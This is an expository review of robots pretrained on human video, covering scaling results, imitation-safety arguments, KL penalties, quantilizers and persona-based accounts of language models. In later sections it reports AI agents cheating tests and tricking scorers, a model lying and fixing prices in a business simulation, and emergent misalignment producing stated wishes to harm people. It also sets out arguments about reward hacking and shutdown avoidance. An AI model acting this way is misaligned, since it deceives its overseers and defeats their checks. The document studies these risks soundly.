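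The finding seems to conflict with EgoScale, in which human video helped a model that had never controlled a robot. But EgoScale used thousands of hours of human video, and Kareer and colleagues used only 14. A model may need a lot of varied experience with actions, possibly from either people or robots, before it can relate the movements of human hands to those of robot grippers. If so, human video can replace much of the robot data used in pretraining, but a few hours of it can't make up for a robot's poor training.

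Even in the Physical Intelligence study, human video was no better than similar data from the robot being tested. It worked nearly as well for sorting eggs and tidying the dresser, but the robot's own data was clearly better for clearing the table.

### Adding human video while robot data stays fixed

Two studies from late 2026 come close to the test that the middle reading requires, and both counted completed tasks on real robots.

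ZimaBlue's first stage trains a video model without action labels. The second adds recordings from several kinds of robot, and the third adapts the model to one robot arm using the public DROID collection. The researchers tested four versions on 12 tasks for which they had given the robot no demonstrations, such as stacking bowls and pressing down a toaster switch, with ten trials each. The version that adapted the video model Wan2.2 directly to DROID succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time. Adding 6,000 hours of robot data raised this to 46.1 per cent. With 60,000 hours of first-person video as well, the success rate was 66.9 per cent, and with 120,000 hours it was 77.8 per cent.

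The first 60,000 hours of video added about 21 points, or 3.3 times the standard error if the trials were independent. The second 60,000 hours added 11 points, about 1.9 times the standard error, so a continued rise is plausible but less certain. Most of the second gain came from four tasks with unfamiliar tablecloths, clutter or flashing lights, where success rose from 35.0 to 57.5 per cent. In ordinary conditions it rose only from 82.9 to 87.9 per cent. DreamZero, which had the same training on DROID but no egocentric video, averaged 53.6 per cent, although its design also differs.

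This is the strongest result so far for learning from first-person video itself, because the video had no action labels. But the pretraining data also included some footage of real and simulated robots, and no version combined only human video and DROID. The experiment therefore can't show whether the human video would have helped as much without the 6,000 hours of robot data.

In a larger version of this experiment, Ma and colleagues trained one world-action model, HumanWAM-Goal, on 14,600 hours of robot data and another on the same data plus 45,900 hours of human data. On 20 tasks with a real robot and no demonstrations, average success rose from 20.0 to 30.5 per cent, a much smaller improvement than ZimaBlue's. The robot also received a picture showing exactly where things should end up.

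Human video made a much bigger difference to robustness in another of their experiments. They trained robots on four tasks and then changed the tablecloth and lighting. Without egocentric pretraining, average success was 2.5 per cent. After pretraining on 50,000 hours of egocentric video, with no robot data before the task demonstrations, it was 67.5 per cent. Together with ZimaBlue's results, this suggests that robots learn which parts of a scene to ignore from video of people's varied homes and workplaces.

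### The results side by side

In the table, most "inferred" labels are software estimates of hand movement. The studies used different tasks and scoring, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Study | Human video (hours) | Action labels on the video | Robot data | Tasks and result | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 1,000 to 20,000 | Inferred, with some from a headset | 20 to 100 demonstrations per task | 5 demonstrated tasks: score from 0.30 to 0.71 | NVIDIA, the developer |
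| DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Inferred | None in pretraining, some in post-training | 14 post-trained tasks: 20, 28, 45 and 53% | Dyna Robotics, the developer |
| π0.5 with human video | 14, in fine-tuning | Inferred, without gripper opening | Large and varied pretraining, plus data for similar tasks | 4 tasks with a new element shown only by people, such as the spice rack: 32 to 71% | Physical Intelligence, the developer |
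| HumanScale | 100 to 5,000 | Inferred | 1,500 demonstrations | 25 undemonstrated tasks: prediction error from 0.0234 to 0.0204 | The study's own researchers |
| ZimaBlue | 0, 60,000 and 120,000 | None | DROID, then 6,000 more hours | 12 undemonstrated tasks: 36.1%, then 46.1% with more robot data, then 66.9 and 77.8% with video | Joy Future Academy, the developer |
| HumanWAM-Goal | 0 and 45,900 | Inferred, with some from tracking equipment | 14,600 hours | 20 undemonstrated tasks: 20.0 to 30.5% | The study's own researchers |

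### What language-model scaling had that these curves lack

In every row of the table, more human video went with better results. The six studies used different methods, so together they are more convincing than any one company's claim. The weak reading of the video claim no longer seems in serious doubt, but the comparison with language models is harder to support.

Language-model developers measured how performance depends on data, model size and computing power together, so they could decide how to divide a budget among them. The robot studies mostly varied the data. NVIDIA leaves open what would happen if the model grew along with the data. A curve that flattens at 100,000 hours of video might mean that more video would add little, or that the network is too small to benefit from it.

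No outside group has reproduced any of these curves. Ma and colleagues have released their 50,000-hour collection, trained models and simulation tests, which makes it possible for others to reproduce theirs.

Robots pretrained on human video fall furthest short of language models on tasks they weren't trained for, some of which language models could do after pretraining alone. EgoScale and DYNA-2 show that human video makes later robot training more effective, but they measured success only after the robot had trained on the tasks. HumanWAM-Goal was tested with and without such training on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of simulated two-armed tasks. It succeeded 13.94 per cent of the time without training on the benchmark and 88.65 per cent on average after training on it. Pretraining on data from people and other robots gave the model a good starting point, but most of its competence came from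 training on the benchmark.

ZimaBlue's 77.8 per cent is the best evidence that this gap can narrow, but the researchers chose the 12 tasks, and most are short jobs such as stacking, opening or closing something. In a 2026 review of robots' abilities, Epoch AI found that robots do not yet perform most industrial and household tasks commercially, and warned that a robot that succeeds at a task in a demonstration may fail at it in deployment. In a fairer test, people outside the company would draw household jobs at random after training, and the robot would be given no demonstrations of them. The comparison with text would have much stronger support if success on those jobs rose steadily with hours of human video while the robot data stayed small and fixed.

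## Whether agents trained on human video would behave like humans

A robot that could do any household job would still worry its owners if they couldn't predict how it would do the job. It might carry a pan of hot oil over a sleeping dog because that was the shortest way to the sink. Training on human video seems to offer some protection, because people in videos rarely do this, and an agent that imitates people should rarely do things no person would do. People should also be able to predict what the agent will do, since they already predict one another well enough to share kitchens and roads.

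*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this argument to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they had that control. An agent that took control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from one. Cohen and Hutter consider agents trained to be as competent as possible much more dangerous.

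Their conclusion applies only to a catastrophe that no human has ever caused, not to safety in general. People injure each other in kitchens and cars every day, and a robot that imitated them accurately could do the same, for example by driving as drunk teenagers do.

### Moving, choosing and wanting

An agent moves like a person if its path and pace look human, for example if its gripper slows smoothly as it nears a cup. It chooses like a person if it makes the choice people would make in the same situation, such as carrying a hot pan around a dog. It wants what people want if it tries to achieve the same ends. For example, a robot that wanted to keep the dog safe would look for another way to do so if its usual route were blocked.

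A robot could copy what people do without sharing their purpose. For example, it might walk around a dog only because people on film usually walk around the rug where the dog sleeps. While the dog was on the rug, nobody could distinguish this robot from one that was protecting the dog. If the dog lay down somewhere else, the robot might not avoid it.

### Humanlike movement without human data

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell human movement from an agent's in a commercial video game. Judges watched two clips of a character running to a target, one controlled by a human player and the other by an agent, and chose the one more likely to show the human. The study used two agents, both trained by reinforcement learning to reach the target quickly. Judges picked the human 84 per cent of the time against one agent and 77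 per cent against the other, although both agents were good at the task.

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) then built an agent that passed a version of this test. The earlier agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved oddly slowly, so the researchers added a penalty for each fault and gave the new agent finer control over its turns. The median judge correctly identified the human half the time, no better than guessing, compared with 83 per cent for the earlier agents.

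These results show that engineers can produce humanlike movement with a few well-chosen penalties, so a short clip in which a robot looks human is weak evidence about how it makes choices and even weaker evidence about its goals. The results don't show that cloning makes behaviour humanlike, because none of these agents learned from recordings of people.

Humanlike behaviour can still be useful. Milani and colleagues cite researchers who argue that self-driving cars must behave enough like people for human drivers to anticipate them. They also mention agents that beat world champions at video games but played so unusually that they were poor teammates for people.

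### Predictable and legible motion

The roboticist Anca Dragan and her colleagues distinguish two ways a robot's motion can be easy to understand. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer the goal from it. For a path $\xi$ and a goal $G$, predictable motion has a high $P(\xi \mid G)$, while legible motion has a high $P(G \mid \xi_{\text{start}})$, where $\xi_{\text{start}}$ is the start of the path.

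Suppose two cups stand side by side and are equally likely targets. People reaching for the right-hand cup start straight ahead 50 per cent of the time and swing wide to the right 10 per cent of the time. For people reaching for the left-hand cup, the figures are 40 per cent and 1 per cent. An observer who sees a straight start can be only 56 per cent sure that the person wants the right-hand cup. A wide swing is less predictable, because people reaching for the right-hand cup make it less often, but it is more legible, because an observer who sees it can be 91 per cent sure that they want that cup.

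Behavioural cloning should mostly produce predictable motion, because it makes common human movements probable and observers expect common movements. Whether the motion is also legible, meaning that it makes the robot's intentions obvious, depends on who was watching the people in the video. The presenter of a tutorial has a reason to make their intentions obvious, but someone cooking alone does not. A robot trained on video of people cooking alone might therefore reach for a knife in an ordinary way and still startle the person beside it.

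### Chess models that make human mistakes

Chess provides better evidence that cloning can reproduce human choices. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia, a network trained on games between people on the website Lichess. Maia predicts which move a person would play, without searching ahead for the best one. Each of its nine versions was trained on players within a narrow band of skill ratings and was most accurate at predicting the moves of players near that band.

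Limiting how far ahead the chess program Stockfish could search, which is the usual way to make it easier to beat, did not have this effect. The stronger versions were still better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including fairly weak ones, so a weakened program may lose as often as a beginner without making the same mistakes.

Even models trained on human chess games often fail to predict the exact move. *Otter* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 53.25 per cent for Maia-2, a later version of Maia, and 55.23 per cent for its own model, which also uses the game's history and the time available. *Matilda* (2026) calls the newer Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (2026), the most accurate predictor of human moves.

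A model with an accuracy near 50 per cent can still capture players' habits well. If players split evenly between two moves, even a perfect model of their habits will be wrong half the time. The safety argument also doesn't require an agent to match a particular person's choice, as long as it chooses something that people might reasonably do. But accuracy doesn't show whether the model's wrong guesses are moves that many people play or moves that nobody would.

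A model that always makes the most common choice does not behave like the people it learned from. Suppose 60 per cent of beginners at a game notice a threat and the rest make one of several different mistakes. An imitator that always plays the most common move will never make those mistakes. Avoiding mistakes in this way would be useful for a kitchen robot, but the robot would not behave like any individual cook.

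*Maia-2* (2024) replaced Maia's separate networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as input. Researchers can make it imitate a weaker or stronger player by changing only the rating, as *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes. The network can therefore make beginner mistakes even though it is able to play better. A robot trained on videos of both careful and careless cooks might similarly learn to imitate either, and a detail as minor as a messy counter could determine which.

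A model that imitates a whole population may not have stable dispositions. People can predict a friend partly because the friend is the same person from one day to the next, but a population model has no such consistency built in. Further training on one person's choices might help. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), fine-tuning the chess model Maia-2 on individual players improved its average accuracy at predicting their moves by only 0.5 per cent. The paper argues that matching moves is a limited way to measure a player's style, so the fine-tuned models may have captured more of it than this figure suggests.

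Chess is also unusually well suited to behavioural cloning, because Lichess records every move, the board shows the whole situation, and the rules define the goal. Maia is therefore evidence that agents can learn to choose like people under those conditions, but it can't show whether an imitator would learn what people want.

### Krueger's worry about copied planning

In a 2019 forum post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that an imitator might learn to plan as people do but without their limits. People often decide by planning, so a good imitator will probably learn something like planning too, but it is unlikely to learn exactly the human version. It might, for example, fail to learn how far ahead people look or when they consider a result good enough. Such an agent could have reasons to gain resources or avoid being switched off, because these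 help with almost any goal.

Suppose a person wipes a table for two minutes and stops when it looks clean. A planner that couldn't tell when the table was clean enough might keep scrubbing, or lock the children out to keep it clean. Krueger himself noted that an imitator's errors might be fairly harmless, and was very uncertain how serious the problem was.

In the post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen, the first author of the extinction paper, proposed a safer route to advanced AI. Researchers would show a group of people images, videos and other material, record how they responded at a keyboard, and train a model to respond the same way. They could then run many fast copies of the model. Under the post, Cohen replied to Krueger that a learner would soon reject the idea that people plan without limits, because such planners would do extreme things that the people in the data never do.

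Under Bayes' rule, this could happen quickly. If each observed action has a probability of 0.5 under the limited planner and 0.25 under the unlimited one, each observation doubles the odds in favour of the limited planner. After 100 observations, the odds have shifted by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure it settled the matter. He pictured a neural network that learns to plan in general before it learns the restrictions people place on planning, and that could be dangerous in the interim.

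Cohen's reply also depends on the data showing when people stop working on a task. For the first two minutes, someone who wants a clean table and someone obsessed with a spotless one may behave identically, so video of those minutes barely changes the odds between the two. The clips that Ma and colleagues took from the internet last a few seconds and would rarely show someone deciding that a job is done, so longer recordings would be better evidence of human restraint.

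Cohen and Hutter later added that a learner has to explain all its data, and that a theory in which people act in ordinary human ways in most situations but plan perfectly in a few would be strangely complicated. They also say that even very thorough human work is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to guarantee a result. This is a strong reply to the fear of a takeover, but a weaker one to the worry that a robot would scrub the table for an hour, because that would depart much less from the data.

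A commenter on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggested using a second network to distinguish the imitator from the human. If the imitator seized control of a lab, the second network should flag this as something the person would not have done. Krueger doubted that imitation good enough to pass such a test would arrive in time to help with the systems built in the coming decades. Devlin and colleagues trained networks to recognise human navigation but advise against using them as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

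### An imitator that asks for help

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the researchers designed an imitator that asks the demonstrator what to do when it is unsure. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's past actions. At each step, it considers a set $\Pi^\alpha$ of the best-supported models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

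$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi'(a \mid h),$$

where $h$ is everything that has happened so far. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking for help.

Suppose a child is standing near the counter. One model assigns a 90 per cent chance that the demonstrator would pour the boiling water and a 10 per cent chance that they would wait. Another assigns 20 and 80 per cent. The imitator then has a 20 per cent chance of pouring, a 10 per cent chance of waiting and a 70 per cent chance of asking.

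Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often as it learns. They also prove that an event that is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts remains unlikely when the imitator acts, unless the imitator drops the correct model from its set. With a suitable setting, it is unlikely to drop that model. Unlike earlier guarantees, this one doesn't assume that the agent can start again after each attempt, which is an advantage for robots because they can't always undo the damage they cause.

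They also simulated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests. In a simple example, there are only two actions, the correct model starts with a tenth of the total weight, and the threshold $\alpha$ for taking models seriously is 0.01. Even for a single step, the formula gives a limit below 100 per cent on an event's probability under the imitator only if the event had less than roughly one chance in $10^{345}$ under the demonstrator. The theorem shows that safe imitation is possible in principle, but its bound is too weak to certify a kitchen robot.

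Video pretraining also violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires someone to be available to answer the imitator's questions, which is impossible with a recording. The correct model of the demonstrator must be among those the imitator considers, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. The strongest results also require an action to have the same effect whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. This can hold when a teleoperator steers the same robot, but not when the demonstrator is a person using their own hands. A company could still add requests for help after pretraining, without relying on the proof.

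### Whose behaviour ends up in the video

Cohen's proposal starts with happy people who are earnestly trying to follow instructions. Web video starts with whoever uploaded something that others wanted to watch. Suppose one person in a hundred gets down from a low roof by jumping, the rest use a ladder, and a jump is 50 times as likely to end up online. Then jumps make up

$$\frac{0.01 \times 50}{0.01 \times 50 + 0.99} \approx 34\%$$

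of the published clips. An agent that imitated these clips faithfully would jump about a third of the time. It would be copying published behaviour, which is more reckless than ordinary behaviour.

Web video also includes deliberate cruelty, and training an agent to imitate the video does not exclude it. Engineers can filter out violent clips or use instructions to steer the agent towards better examples. Carelessness is harder to filter because it usually causes no accident. For example, a clip of a cook who leaves a knife at the edge of the counter looks like any other cooking clip unless the knife falls.

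Commissioned first-person video should cause fewer of these problems, because a company can choose contributors and ask them to work carefully. But people who know they are being recorded may behave better than usual, and people paid by the finished task may hurry. Either way, the footage would not show why contributors are cautious.

Even ordinary human behaviour might be too dangerous for machines used in large numbers. Suppose a person slams something down in anger in one household task in 10,000. If 100,000 robots copied people exactly and each did 20 tasks a day, they would slam something down 200 times a day. They would also all have the same bad habits, because they would run the same policy. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* favours running a faithful simulation of a person faster as technology improves. That could make a good researcher more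 productive, but it would also leave others less time to catch the simulation's mistakes.

### Strange situations and different bodies

An agent that closely matches people in ordinary scenes may still behave differently from them elsewhere, as De Haan and colleagues' brake-light example showed. One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* also shared a concern that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. A household robot would often be in circumstances unusual for a person. It could stir a pot for nine hours without getting tired, and many strangers might give it orders. Video would contain few examples of what a sensible person does in those circumstances.

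A robot may also behave differently from people because its body is different. People in videos lift eggs out of boiling water with a spoon because the water would hurt their hands. A robot that copied the movement would use a spoon too, but one that learned only the goal of getting the egg out might reach in with a metal gripper and splash anyone nearby. People would find this hard to anticipate because they would never consider reaching in themselves.

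Some robots trained on video don't imitate people's choices. V-JEPA 2, for example, searches for movements that should lead to the goal shown in an image, and the search doesn't favour the way a person would do the job. The argument from imitation applies much better to a policy cloned from human movements than to a planner that uses video only to predict results, even if both learned from the same footage.

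### How to test for a disposition

DreamZero, ZimaBlue and DYNA-2 scored robots on how well they completed tasks. A test of dispositions would instead measure whether a robot kept behaving in a certain way when the situation changed, and whether training on human video caused that behavior.

Experimenters could test the habit of checking for a child's hand before pouring hot water. They could record people and robots in the same kitchens, using a dummy hand and cold water, and compare how often each stopped and how much people differed from one another. They could then move the hand somewhere unusual, replace it with a wooden spoon, or tell the robot to hurry. If the robot stopped for the spoon but not for the moved hand, it would have learned something other than care for the child.

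Experimenters could find out where the habit came from by training three copies of the robot on the same robot data. The first would also learn from human video, the second would get no human video, and the third would get the same amount of video as the first, but without the careful pourers. If the first copy stopped more often than both of the others, the habit probably came from examples of human care.

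The experimenters could test predictability separately by pausing recordings of the robot and of people and asking observers what each would do next. If observers predicted people well but the robot badly, that would show that the robot's humanlike movements were misleading them.

Detecting rare behaviour would require many trials. If a robot pours safely near a child 3,000 times in a row, experimenters can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000, but only for situations like those they tested. They could run many more trials in simulation, although the simulated child would have to move as unpredictably as a real one.

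## Whether humanlike behaviour survives training for results

Few robots that learn from people rely on imitation alone. Physical Intelligence's $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ improves through practice, V-JEPA 2 searches for the movement with the best predicted result, and VPT, the Minecraft agent, needed reinforcement learning to make its best tools. These methods favour actions that lead to success, whether or not a person would take them.

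Suppose a robot trained to imitate people on video pauses for five steps before pouring hot water, because the people look around for children first. The method behind $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ scores an action by how much closer it brings the robot to finishing, so skipping the pause counts as a gain of five steps. Training would penalize skipping it only if a child's hand got in the way, which no company would allow, so the pause could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

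### A penalty for leaving the imitated policy

The usual safeguard is to penalise the agent for departing from the policy it learned by imitation. Let $\pi_0$ be the imitated policy, $r(a)$ the reward for action $a$ in a given situation, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Engineers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

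The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours actions that were rare under the old one. To find the best policy, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, then sets the derivative for each action to zero:

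$$r(a) - \beta\left(\ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy therefore takes the imitated probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose a robot can clear a table quickly by tipping everything on it into a bin. The imitated policy does this one time in 1,000, and tipping earns 1 point more reward than carrying the plates to the sink. At $\beta = 1$, the reward multiplies the odds of tipping by about 2.7, so the robot does it 0.3 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so the robot does it 96 per cent of the time.

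The change is also abrupt. At $\beta = 0.2$ the figure is still only 13 per cent, but halving the penalty to 0.1 makes the lapse the robot's normal behaviour. Doubling the reward advantage has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a penalty that works well on one task may be much too weak on another.

An action with zero probability under $\pi_0$ stays at zero however large the reward. A perfect model of someone who would never tip the table would therefore rule it out, but a model learned from finite video may still give it a small probability. After watching 1,000 relevant decisions in which nobody tipped a table, a cautious statistician might still put the chance at about one in 1,000. By the same reasoning, keeping the probability of this shortcut below 1 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$ would take about 2.2 million such observations. Far fewer would be available for situations that people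 rarely film.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this problem arises more generally. When the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. They say that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, though an experiment with a language model suggested that the result could matter in practice. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The help-seeking imitator that Cohen designed with Hutter and Nanda follows a rule of this sort, because it excludes an action if even one well-supported model gives that action no probability.

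Errors in the reward can also make the penalty ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concerns rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose a camera glitch earns 1,000 points, and the imitated policy triggers it once in a million attempts. A robot that triggered it in 1 per cent of attempts would gain about 10 points per attempt on average, while the KL divergence would be only 0.08. The robot would look almost unchanged and score much higher, but it would be no better at clearing tables.

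Training can also become unstable when the imitated policy's actions vary too little. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reduced the spread of a cloned policy's actions while keeping the average action, and therefore its quality, the same. As the spread shrank, the penalty terms exploded and training became unstable.

### Taylor's quantilizer

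Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the reward. Her "quantilizer" ranks the actions people might take by expected reward, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one at random in proportion to how often people would take it (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the best 1 per cent of human behaviour.

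No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, since the quantilizer only discards the other actions and scales up the rest. For any measure of harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\, c(a) \leq \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, c(a).$$

A harm that would happen once in a million imitated actions therefore happens at most once in 10,000 actions at $q = 0.01$. This limit applies even if nobody has listed the harms beforehand. The robot in the table example would tip the table at most 10 per cent of the time, even if the reward for doing so were a thousand times larger.

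A robot can get a similar guarantee by drawing 100 candidate movements from its cloned policy and performing the one with the highest predicted reward. It can't perform a harmful movement that it hasn't drawn, so a harmful movement is at most 100 times as likely as under the cloned policy alone. V-JEPA 2's search has no such limit, because its candidates don't come from human behaviour.

The bound helps little when the harm is already common in human behaviour. Suppose 99 cooks in 100 check that the gas is off before they leave the kitchen, and the other one saves a few seconds by not checking. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that ranked their behaviour by speed could skip the check every time without breaking the bound. Any bias in which behaviour people publish also carries over to the bound.

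Long tasks weaken the guarantee further. If a disaster requires three particular choices and the robot quantilizes each one separately at $q = 0.01$, the probability of the disaster can rise by a factor of $100^3$, or a million. Quantilizing whole imitated plans would limit the factor to 100, but the robot would have to choose a plan before it started, without knowing what would happen along the way.

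The forum post *When to use quantilization* points out that the method also assumes actions may be much worse than the stated reward suggests, but not much better. If ordinary behaviour does a lot of good that the reward leaves out, a quantilizer may lose that good by departing from the behaviour, and only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. The post leaves open whether useful real tasks meet the conditions. A household robot might meet them on routine jobs in which people almost never cause serious harm, but it would have to give up any improvement on the best human behaviour.

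### Human-regularised search in chess and Diplomacy

Experiments with games show that an agent can become stronger without becoming less humanlike. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with Maia, a chess model that imitates human players at a given level. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 was clearly weaker than those players except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. The researchers added a search that looks ahead for good moves but favours the moves Maia rates as likely.

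A moderate preference for Maia's moves raised accuracy at predicting these players' moves from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent, but the weakest preference tested lowered it to 52.4. For players rated 1100 to 1199, the best setting raised accuracy only from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent, and the weakest preference lowered it to 47.4. A similar method raised accuracy at predicting professional Go players' moves from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. Some settings predicted human moves better than the original model did and also beat it in more than 90 per cent of games.

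This is probably because strong players plan, so a network that only imitates their moves misses part of how they choose them. Some training or search for results can therefore make an imitator more like a person. Predictions were poorer with a weak preference, which fits Krueger's worry about imitators that plan without human limits.

Diplomacy is a better test of whether people can work with such an agent, because its seven players compete for territory but can hardly win without cooperating. Jacob and colleagues used a version in which players can communicate only through their moves. They subtracted a KL penalty from the expected score, as in the formula above. With a strong penalty, their agent predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty, it slightly outscored a search with no penalty and also predicted human moves better.

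Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the penalty throughout reinforcement learning. They entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, none of whom knew which player was the agent. The two versions averaged 27 and 26 per cent of the points, compared with an equal share of 14 per cent, and ranked first and third among players with at least five games. The margins of error were too wide to show that they were better than the best people. An agent trained without human games averaged 13 per cent and came 32nd.

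In another comparison, starting from imitation was not enough to keep an agent close to human play, which bears directly on robots that learn from video before they practise. The agent, DNVI, began with networks trained on human games, then played against itself without a penalty for departing from human play. It grew worse at predicting human moves as training continued, and scored 15 per cent in a pool of other agents, about half as much as Diplodocus.

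Diplodocus's own moves may have been less humanlike than these results suggest. It used penalties of up to 0.1 to model the other players, but after the opening turn it chose its own moves with a penalty of only 0.0001. With a penalty that small, the formula gives a move that people play one time in 1,000 about a 50% chance of being chosen if it raises the expected score by 0.07 percentage points. The agent's candidate moves came from a network trained to stay close to human play, which limited how strange they could be. But Bakhtin and colleagues measured humanlikeness on that network, not on the agent's final choices.

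Both studies also rewarded the agent for winning, which is what the players wanted. The studies show that a penalty can keep an agent's conventions close to people's, but not that it would stop a robot from exploiting a badly written reward.

### What training for results did to text-trained models

Language models are the nearest precedent for an agent that first learns from human behaviour and then trains on something narrower. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many real and fictional characters, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. If they are right, people can predict much of what the model will do by asking what sort of person would behave as it did in training.

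Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way changes its behaviour much more broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that slipping security holes into someone's program is evidence of a malicious character, so training on it makes the model more like that character in general. When researchers later changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, so that writing it was consistent with being helpful, the broad change did not appear.

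The same thing could happen to a robot. Suppose 5 per cent of the cooks in its training videos are careless, and careless cooks are ten times as likely as careful ones to leave the crumbs under a toaster. If training worked like Bayes' rule, rewarding the robot once for leaving the crumbs would raise the probability that it imitates a careless cook from 5 to 34 per cent, and a second reward would raise that probability to 84 per cent. The robot might then become careless with hot water too, though nobody had rewarded it for that. Marks and colleagues think that treating all post-training as an update of this kind is somewhat too strong for the evidence, so the example is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

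The broad change is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how well its answers would score afterwards. What a model learned earlier therefore seems to influence where the damage appears, which is consistent with the idea that the narrow training selects from characters the model already had.

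Studies of these models' internal activity support the idea more directly. Marks and colleagues describe work on GPT-4o that found a pattern of activity which strongly controlled emergent misalignment and also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. But they are unsure how complete their account is. In one of their own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message announcing the result of a coin flip that would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. It gave the outcome leading to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent. The model before post-training typically showed no such preference, so post-training had influenced what the model wrote for the user as well as for the Assistant.

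A humanlike character can still behave badly. In a business simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. People do both, so a penalty for unhuman behaviour might not have prevented them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an August 2026 inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the OpenAI agents involved in the July hack of Hugging Face found within four hours a universal way to cheat on the test they were taking, then spent days trying to trick its scorer.

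It is uncertain whether human character types will survive much heavier training. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, which summarises a longer post by Marks and colleagues on the company's research blog, says that models with longer and more intensive post-training might become less like characters. In the full post, Marks and colleagues say that the idea that models behave like characters did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This is an informal impression from people who work with Anthropic's models rather than a measurement.

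### How far the precedent applies to video

Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect a weaker effect in robots. Developers usually train chat assistants to do things a helpful person might do, in the medium the model learned from, so reusing a human character is an easy way to succeed. The researchers contrast this with training a model to produce outputs that move robotic arms, and they also suggest that characters might matter less in systems that handle unfamiliar kinds of sensor data or directly run machinery in hundreds of factories. A robot learning motor commands for an unfamiliar body is closer to those cases than a chatbot is.

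Video may also teach less about character than text does. A novel can describe what someone wants and how they behave over many years, while a five-second clip of two hands may show only that someone closed a drawer. Longer web videos with faces and speech show more about character. Many robots also have a language component pretrained on text, and they might inherit characters from it. Emergent misalignment could then spread through that component even if the video had taught the robot nothing about character.

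Penalising departures from human behaviour is also harder with video. Engineers can compute the penalty only if the imitated policy gives a probability for each robot action, but a video generator gives probabilities for pictures. A penalty based on pictures could discourage a robot from tipping a table, which looks strange, but not from crushing a child's fingers in a grip that looks gentle. Engineers could instead use a policy already trained on robot commands, but that training may have removed some of the habits learned from human video.

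For now, most robots get little practice, which helps preserve humanlike behaviour. Forty attempts at a task give a policy few chances to find a shortcut no human would take, compared with the 1.3 million episodes that VPT needed. This effect will weaken if companies move practice into simulation, where attempts are easy to run in large numbers and nobody watches most of them.

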